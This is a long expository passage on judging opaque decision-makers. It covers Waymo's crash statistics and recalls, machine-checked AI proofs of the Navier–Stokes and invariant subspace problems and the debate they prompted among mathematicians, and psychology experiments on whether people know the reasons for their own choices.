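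The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Federal rules then required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers therefore asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have called the police about each incident. By that test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were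 also rear-ended 40 per cent less often, but there were so few cases that this difference could be chance.

Both comparisons favour Waymo, but in some cities they disagree about the size of the gap. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. Part of the difference comes from the human baselines. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27. In Phoenix the two figures are 1.95 and 1.33, a gap that the correction for unreported crashes can explain. That correction is not enough to explain the San Francisco gap. The rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo concentrated on the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's baseline is a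 closer match for its taxis' routes, but much of the 90 per cent depends on it. Against the IIHS baseline, Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city, 0.67 per million miles, would be about half the human rate.

### Objections to the comparison

Many driverless cars are empty, so they have no passengers to injure. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using federal reports on several operators' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap in severity. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes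 show much the same reduction as injury crashes.

Jang also found a weakness in the reports, which the operators write. A language model that sorted them by crash type identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their accounts. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of text, much of it with passages blacked out.

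In August 2026 a driver in Denver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that both drivers blamed the Waymo for stopping suddenly for no reason. Waymo said that the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and the police cited the driver who had followed too closely. If driverless cars often brake in ways that surprise people, a low rate of hitting others would make their driving look better than it is. Jang looked for a sign of this in rear-end crashes and did not find one. The driverless cars that were hit from behind were already stationary in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for cars with human drivers.

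Other critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says companies can use dashboards of totals as public relations that play down odd failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

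The age of other people's cars explains little of Waymo's advantage in insurance claims. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, which often have emergency braking. It is harder to remove drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare driverless cars either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. The first standard is right for a city that wants fewer crashes, but it is less useful to a sober, careful woman deciding whether to drive herself home.

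### Deaths, new cities and new versions

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on the city streets where they operated. Even if the true reduction were half of what the company reports, chance could not plausibly explain it. The evidence on deaths is much more limited.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in their 50 million driverless miles. By the 3/n rule, that excludes only rates above 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each car. At the human rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes over its 271 million miles. According to Westword, it had been in three by late August 2026. In two of them, human drivers ran into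 the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, in Dallas, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo. Nobody has held Waymo at fault in any of them. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would still be in three or fewer over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate. It points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunkenness and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes, and its reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely. But this assumes that a machine's serious crashes are fatal about as often as a person's, and a new kind of failure could change that. In 2023 a driverless car from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her as it drove on, which few human drivers would have done.

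Waiting cannot show whether driverless cars are safe, because only driving produces a track record. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than holding them back until they are much safer. More than 36,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so this is a strong argument for starting before the evidence on deaths is complete. The argument assumes that the cars are slightly safer, but a company can reduce the harm if they aren't by starting with few cars on slow streets.

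The same problem recurs on a smaller scale in each new city. When Waymo reached Atlanta, its miles in Phoenix were some evidence of how it would do there, but only local driving could confirm it. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a statistically significant difference. It plans to open next in Denver, where it snows, but none of the cities in its published record gets appreciable snow.

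The record also pools every version of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group for statistical tests. A short stretch of driving is enough to assess minor crashes, but a single version would have to drive for about 16 months at the fleet's present pace before a complete absence of deaths was meaningful evidence of its safety. A company that is still improving its software is unlikely to leave it unchanged for that long.

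### Why one short test is enough for a person

A learner driver gets a licence after a test of perhaps 15 miles. An examiner who treated the learner as an unknown machine would learn almost nothing from it. By the 3/n rule, 15 miles without a crash shows only that the learner crashes less than once every five miles, whereas the human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about one reported crash every 246,000 miles. A learner who crashed once every 50 miles on average would finish the test without a crash about three times in four.

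The examiner also watches how the learner checks the mirrors, judges gaps and slows for a crossing. These observations are useful because the examiner knows how people who do those things tend to drive. The learner has a body and senses like everyone else's, fears injury, and has spent some seventeen years among moving objects and other people. If she stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat, nobody needs to check that she would stop for one in a yellow coat or for a child in a costume. She will probably worry about drowning if she sees a flooded road, although no examiner has asked her about floods.

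Her likely failures are familiar as well. New drivers misjudge speed and overestimate themselves, and older ones drink, fall asleep or look at their phones. Alcohol laws, insurance prices for the young and eyesight tests all respond to known ways people fail or differ. So the licence rests mainly on the record of the millions of drivers who passed the same test before her, and the 15 miles show that she belongs among them. This works only as far as people resemble one another, and some philosophers argue from that resemblance that human opacity is easier to accept than a machine's.

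Nobody has comparable grounds for inferring how a driverless car will handle new situations from how it has handled past ones. Its record is good evidence about similar conditions, but telling which conditions are similar takes some knowledge of the system. Two streets that look the same to a person may differ in a feature that affects the network. This is another form of the generality problem, which computational reliabilists also face.

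### Updates, floods and school buses

The derivation of 3/n assumed a fixed failure rate and independent miles, but a software update can change the rate. Engineers who retrain a network to handle one situation adjust weights that it also uses in others, so improving its handling of that situation can cause faults in ones that seemed unrelated. Learning to drive a van does not normally make a person worse at responding to red lights.

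A change of setting can have the same effect without any change to the software. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and its good record on city streets did not reveal a problem that appeared after the cars began driving on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes how some cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did not recognise the construction zone.

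Two earlier recalls concerned situations that most learner drivers would handle without practice. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo admits that its cars could stop for a school bus and then move off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it admits that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

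The flood recall covered 3,791 cars across six cities. This was apparently the whole fleet, which had grown by nearly 90 per cent in about eight months, according to The Next Web (2026). Some of 3,791 human drivers would also drive into floodwater, but they would mostly make that mistake separately. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so one storm could put many of them at risk on the same afternoon.

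Shared faults also make a long record less informative than its mileage suggests. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a city where roads flooded on only three days, and no car had trouble on those days. This is a very large sample of ordinary traffic, but for floods it is closer to a sample of three, because every car was running the same software in the same storm. Three floods without trouble are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a fault that appears in up to 63 per cent of floods. Putting more cars on the same streets would quickly increase the mileage but hardly increase the number of floods.

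### What engineers can do with software

Shared software also lets a company address a fault in all its cars at once, whereas a driving school cannot correct a habit in thousands of former pupils at once. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that every affected car had received an interim update for the flooding fault by 20 April 2026, four days before Waymo began the formal recall.

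Engineers can also test software in ways they cannot test a person. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Engineers can rerun the same near-collision with a slightly faster cyclist or a wetter road, and repeat the whole set for each new version before release. This answers much of the worry about updates, since a version that has never driven on the road may still have passed tests covering millions of simulated miles. The cars also record their own collisions, including the change in speed, whereas around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

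But engineers have to think of a situation before they can simulate it, and simulated water or road signs may differ from real ones in ways that affect how the network responds. Waymo tests each version before release, but the faults with school buses, floods and construction zones still reached the road. The company can now check every later version for them. It also runs the tests itself, so outsiders must take most of what it reports on trust, including the results, the number of scenarios and who chose them.

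Outsiders can check the crash record only for companies that publish their mileage, and only Waymo does so in usable detail. Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require every operator to report miles by month, place and mode of operation. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet would have about ten injury crashes in a typical four weeks. If it reported its miles each month, an analyst could probably detect within a month of release that an update had doubled that number. If an update made the cars drive into floodwater, the figures would not show the problem until it rained.

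## Machine-checked proofs found by AI

If a mathematical proof is correct, the theorem is true, no matter who or what found the proof or how many wrong ones came first. Mathematicians can therefore check each result individually. A driverless taxi company needs a record of hundreds of millions of miles because nobody can check a car's next turn before the car makes it. In 2026 AI systems settled two famous problems with proofs that could be checked, though no human could have followed the searches that found them.

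### A fluid and an operator

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

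OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid flow that speeds up without limit. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit and use the Navier–Stokes equation to calculate the force that would drive it, but normally that force becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's flow, the other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force, which is what remains, stays smooth.

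The company began its search on 1 September 2026 with many AI agents running on a model it was still training. It asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. It then used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. In total, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 700 years to read them all.

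The other result is about transformations of space. If you spin a globe, every point on it moves except those on its axis. The line through the poles is an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation carries the line onto itself. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation has such a line. Mathematicians had asked since the middle of the last century whether anything similar holds in the infinite-dimensional space ℓ², whose points are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Specifically, they asked whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A bounded operator is a linear transformation that stretches no point by more than some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains every point that its members approach arbitrarily closely.

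The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample on 14 November. Claude built the operator as a limit of simpler ones that act on ever larger finite blocks. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a more modest problem, and it changed how the blocks fit together. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the company published it in five pages on 2 December.

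### How Lean checks a proof

Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals k + k for some k. So the proof begins with m = a + a and n = b + b, and must supply a number c for which m + n = c + c. Suppose the author offers c = a + b. The kernel now requires a justification for

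(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).

A human reader accepts this at a glance. In Lean it takes several uses of two earlier theorems, which state that the order and the grouping of a sum do not affect the result. Each of those theorems has a proof that goes back to the definition of addition. If the author offers c = a instead, no such justification exists and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel can be much simpler than the system that searches for proofs, because it does not have to find c or guess which approach is promising.

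Writing out every step makes proofs very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude converted the theorem's known proof into Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. The finished version is about 13 million lines long, by Anthropic's count. For Navier–Stokes, the conversion and the check took another 17 hours. AI did most of this work too, but that does not weaken the result, because the kernel checks every step the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it.

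People still rely on the kernel, the core of the proof checker. Programmers have found errors in such cores before, so it helps that outsiders can repeat the check with different software. An unsigned review, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), rebuilt Anthropic's proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers, two of them written in languages other than Lean. The reviewers traced the proof back through 55,855 definitions and theorems to Lean's three standard axioms and found no gaps. As a test, they also gave one checker a copy with one of those axioms removed, and it rejected the copy. A false theorem could pass all three checks only if each program accepted a bad step.

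### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against the statement somebody typed, which may not be the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone enters it in Lean and forgets the word "positive", the typed statement is false even though the theorem is true. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a correct one-line proof refutes the typed statement.

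Leaving the word "closed" out of the invariant subspace problem also reverses its answer and makes the question easy. Take any operator T and any point x other than zero, and collect all the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on. Applying T to one of these combinations gives another, so the collection is an invariant subspace. It cannot be all of ℓ², because a standard theorem rules out building that space from finite combinations of a countable list of points. Every operator therefore has an invariant subspace if the subspace need not be closed. Go Check Yourself proved this in Lean as a control, and confirmed that Anthropic's proof fails if someone deletes "closed" from it.

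Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes small differences between the two versions, such as a factor of two in one estimate. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, as Go Check Yourself did, and decide whether they express the original question. This is far less work than reading the whole proof.

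Even an official question can differ from the one people care about. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". The official wording accepts a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, which is what OpenAI proved. However carefully Lean checked it, the proof does not settle whether a fluid left to itself can break down.

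### Ramanujan's goddess

Mathematicians have long accepted results from sources they cannot explain. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. He said that the goddess Namagiri showed him formulas in dreams. Many of his results were true, and some were astonishing, but several of his early claims about prime numbers were false, and he could not reliably tell which were which. Hardy and others looked for proofs. Once they had proved a formula, its source no longer mattered to whether it was true. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the general point in 1938, when he separated the context in which someone discovers an idea from the context in which they justify it.

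Human readers also make mistakes when they check proofs. *Historias de la IA* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) compares Lean with Nick Katz, the colleague Andrew Wiles relied on to check his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Katz's questions exposed a gap after Wiles had announced the proof in 1993, and repairing it took about a year. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced that operators on Hilbert spaces, the family to which ℓ² belongs, always have closed invariant subspaces. Within days they learned of a gap they could not close, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had settled the problem for a wider class of spaces, announced the same positive answer, which the Lean proof shows is wrong.

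So mathematicians don't need to understand the AI system itself at all. They don't need its track record, because a system that produced 99 bad proofs for every good one would only waste computing time. They also don't need to know its reasons or how it works. Its motives don't matter either, since a proof that passes the check is valid even if the system meant to deceive.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

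In the dispute that followed, the complaint was that people did not understand the proof. Nobody wanted to trace what the 10,000 agents had done. Computers had drawn this complaint before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what counts as a proof. Until then, a mathematician could go through a proof and see that it held. No one could do that here, so knowledge of the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. He compared this to imaginary Martians whose mathematician, Simon, was so brilliant that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

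Lean resolves part of Tymoczko's worry. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof, including the computer's cases, for a similar checker called Coq, so mathematicians no longer had to depend on special-purpose programs. But they still have no short account of why four colours are enough. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy had been mainly about people's wish to understand the theorem, rather than about whether it was true. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts that Thurston replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding.

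By that measure, OpenAI's proof had achieved little by late September. James Maynard of Oxford told reporters for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page paper was "not written for humans", though it might help the field after serious rewriting. Both believed the proof was correct. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers dating from 1859, in 17 million lines of Lean. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University did not yet understand that proof either, but he accepted that it was true because the computer is "way pickier than I am", as he says in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

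Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao posted a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) describes famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of a new insight, which others would then simplify over years of talks and discussion until it reached textbooks and students. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks and can solve them without starting this process. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will use up good problems, leave earlier authors without credit and break the chain of teaching between generations. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares solving problems this way to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by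 OpenAI's methods*.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that it ranks understanding above solving problems. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse, and he does not want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. But he also recalls that at about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and discovered patterns in the differences between successive cubes and higher powers. When he later met the topic in lessons, he understood it much better than he would have without that attempt. A child who can look up a finished proof may never make such an attempt.

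Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested, and that no individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages that prove the classification of the finite simple groups. He sees building on verified machine proofs as an extension of this practice. This is a good reason not to demand that each user understand each theorem, but it is a weaker answer to Maynard, because specialists do understand the parts of the classification, whereas nobody yet had a comparable grasp of the main ideas of the Navier–Stokes proof. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced.

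The invariant subspace result suggests that the loss need not be permanent. Its proof is five pages long, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) searches the proofs that OpenAI released in October for methods that people could reuse, and classifies the work on operators as a new construction. But someone has to want to study and explain these proofs, and explaining a theorem brings less prestige than being the first to prove it.

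### Decisions without a checker

Lean can check a proof because someone can write down exactly what a correct answer is, and because the proof contains everything needed to check it. A bank's score for a baker has neither advantage. Whether she would repay the loan depends on the next few years, and if the bank refuses her, nobody finds out. Examining the number that the pneumonia model gave a patient with asthma could not have shown whether she would survive at home.

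Some decisions can be checked only when they go one way. If screening software marks a spot on a mammogram, doctors can take a tissue sample, but if it misses a cancer, they have no marked spot to sample, and the error may emerge only a year or two later. Engineers can prove that a car's braking program always brakes when the measured distance to an obstacle falls below a set value. But the proof assumes that the measurement is right and that the car's neural network has recognised the obstacle, and nobody can formally check that recognition without a formal definition of things like a child in a costume or a flooded lane, which nobody has.

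Without a checker, the bank manager can still do what she did at the start, and ask the loan officer why he refused.

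## Stockings, swapped photographs and the reasons people give

The loan officer's answer helps his manager only if the officer knows why he refused the baker. Most people assume they know such things about themselves. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, ran five survey experiments on what people believe about introspection. Participants did not think they could observe everything in their own minds, but they overestimated how much they could, especially about their decisions. To test the reason someone gives for a choice, a researcher needs to know something about the choice that the person does not. Psychologists have arranged this by hiding the real cause of a choice and by lying to people about what they chose.

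### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and then asked them why. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, report that people strongly preferred the pairs on the right. Their fuller 1978 account gives the shares, from left to right, as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven in roughly one such survey in 70.

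People explained their choices by features such as the knit, weave or sheerness of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. The two researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people through the smell of the garments. It also appeared when 378 people judged four nightgowns that differed from one another.

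In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example they thought of in various categories. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cases, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10 to 20 per cent. Asked why they had said Tide, students answered that it was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. These reasons may be true, but they can't explain why memorising the pairs doubled the share of expected answers. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. But their answers did not match the real effect. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

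These experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general. Nisbett and Wilson say that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### How people arrive at a reason

People explain their choices quickly and confidently, so if they have no access to the real causes, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people infer their reasons instead of remembering how a choice came about. Without realising it, they ask themselves what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way. They draw the answer from rules they have learned, from common beliefs about human behaviour, or from a loose association between the supposed cause and its effect. People would find a fine knit a plausible reason to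 like a pair of stockings, but not the pair's place on a table. If a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he worked out why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies were not at this one.

If this is right, an outsider who shares the same beliefs should explain a person's judgement about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Five facts varied from file to file: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The researchers measured each fact's effect on the average judgement by comparing the ratings of women who had read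 it with those of women who had not. They then asked the readers how much each fact had influenced them, and asked observers who had seen no file how much such a fact would influence their own judgement.

The table gives the agreement between these answers as correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement about the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
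|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader likes her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

On intelligence, the readers were very accurate, but the observers were at least as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects, and the observers did about as badly. Readers and observers agreed closely throughout, which is strong evidence that both groups drew on the same common beliefs. The evidence that readers had no insight of their own is weaker, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9.

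The theory also predicts that people will report their reasons accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and remember, when it is a plausible cause of what they did, and when few other plausible causes could mislead them. If a stranger hits a man, the man will say correctly why he dislikes the stranger. The readers were accurate about intelligence because everybody knows that academic success is supposed to be a sign of it. Nisbett and Wilson also expect accurate reports from university admissions officers and car mechanics, who are trained in what to look for and corrected when they depart from the rules. Accuracy should fall over time, because people forget what was in front of them and rely on stock explanations instead.

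A loan officer is trained to weigh an applicant's debts, so he will probably be right when he says that he did. His manager could have guessed as much from the training manual. Cortés and colleagues found that unexpected sunshine slightly raised approval rates, but he is unlikely to mention the weather because hardly anyone would think of it as a reason to lend. Nisbett and Wilson accept a report as evidence that someone is aware of what influenced him only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider with a general description of the situation.

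Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person can have an advantage over an observer in explaining her own behavior, because she knows what she was paying attention to, what she intended and much of her own history. A man who has always hated strangers slapping him on the back, for example, may explain his irritation better than a bystander could. In their view, he is still inferring the cause, but from more facts.

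### Causes that are not reasons

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the people in the stocking study may have been right to deny that position influenced them. People usually look along a row from left to right, comparing each item with the one before. Suppose a woman prefers the current pair as long as it is no worse than the last. The second pair is no worse than the first, so she switches to it, and for the same reason she switches to the third and then the fourth. She ends up with the right-most pair without having considered position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be strange to tell her that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had made the basic point in 1978.

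This rule probably explains part of the effect, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected a habit of shopping around before settling. But not everyone can have followed it, because it leads to the right-most pair and 60 per cent chose another. It also doesn't fully support the reasons people gave. A woman who followed it would have grounds to say that no earlier pair was better than the last, but not that the last had a superior knit. Newell and Shanks accept that the rule can lead people to believe, wrongly, that one item is better, but they still count quality as the correct answer when she is asked what she based her choice on.

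Her belief about quality may have been her motivating reason, while position was only a cause of that belief. The same could be true of the loan officer. Sunshine might make a baker's sales forecast look a little more convincing, so he approves the loan and honestly says the forecast convinced him. On a cloudy day he might find the same forecast thin and refuse. He would be giving his real reason both times. But his manager also wants to know whether two similar applicants will get the same answer, and for that she needs to know how the weather affects his decisions.

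*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a similar complaint. It argues that researchers have expected introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision and with looking back on it afterwards. On this view, a woman may know that she compared the stockings, found one pair finer and chose it, without knowing what made it seem finer. This defends introspection by narrowing what it should reveal, but people who ask for reasons usually want to know the causes too.

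Kozuch and Nichols question the other side's concept of a process. In a later textbook, Nisbett and Lee Ross describe a mental process as the means by which one mental event influences another, and say that people can only infer it, not observe it. Kozuch and Nichols point out that if this is true by definition, no experiment was needed to establish it. Experiments can, however, test whether people make these inferences well.

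The stocking study is a poor test of how well people can explain their choices, because all four pairs were the same and anyone who named a difference in quality was bound to be wrong. It provides little evidence about choices between things that differ in ways people care about, where they often do know which factors influenced them. Newell and Shanks also cite several later studies in which people explained or predicted their own responses better than observers could, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson had claimed.

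### Explaining a face one did not choose

By the early 2000s this argument had stalled, partly because nobody had a reason report that was certainly false to compare with an ordinary one. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University used a card trick to produce such reports. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, each with a copy of the other hidden behind it, and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid both photographs face down and, on some trials, slid the hidden card across the table in place of the chosen one. On those trials the participant picked up a picture of the face she had rejected, and the experimenter asked why she had chosen it.

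Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps on the spot. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) adds the swaps that participants mentioned afterwards in interviews, which brings the total to no more than 26 per cent. The paper calls this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". In a new experiment, 80 people each judged 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair. They had to explain six of their choices, and in three of those the experimenter had swapped the cards. Participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps.

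The others explained a choice they had not made. One said that the woman reminded them of a good friend. Another said that the choice had been easier this time because this face looked much more alive, with more spark in the eyes. A third praised a "generous nose". These explanations are confabulations, at least when offered as reasons for the original choice, because they describe the woman the participants had not chosen.

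The researchers had expected people defending a face they did not prefer to sound less emotional, less specific and less certain than people explaining a real choice. In the 2005 study, independent raters who did not know which reports were which found no difference on any of the three. For the 2006 paper, the team compared 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of faces that participants had actually chosen. They counted types of words and used a statistical method that compares texts by meaning. In one condition, they encouraged participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed more. They found very few differences.

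So an interviewer can't rely on fluency, detail or confidence to tell a true report of someone's reasons from a false one. The similarity between true and false reports doesn't establish that people also make up their ordinary reasons. Someone who is drawn to large eyes might truthfully give that as her reason for choosing one face, and then, holding the wrong photograph, notice that this woman has large eyes too. A participant may also have answered an easier question, about what was attractive in the face in front of her.

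Detection rates also vary considerably. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports a set of experiments in which participants choosing between faces missed only 27 per cent of swaps at the time. Some participants may notice a swap and say nothing. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which participants reported more mismatches when the researchers gave them cues that the experimenter was less competent. Most people do not expect a scientist to deceive them, so a participant who is slightly puzzled by a photograph may decide that the mistake is hers. Politeness or misplaced trust might therefore explain some of the silence, but not why people then described the wrong face with such enthusiasm.

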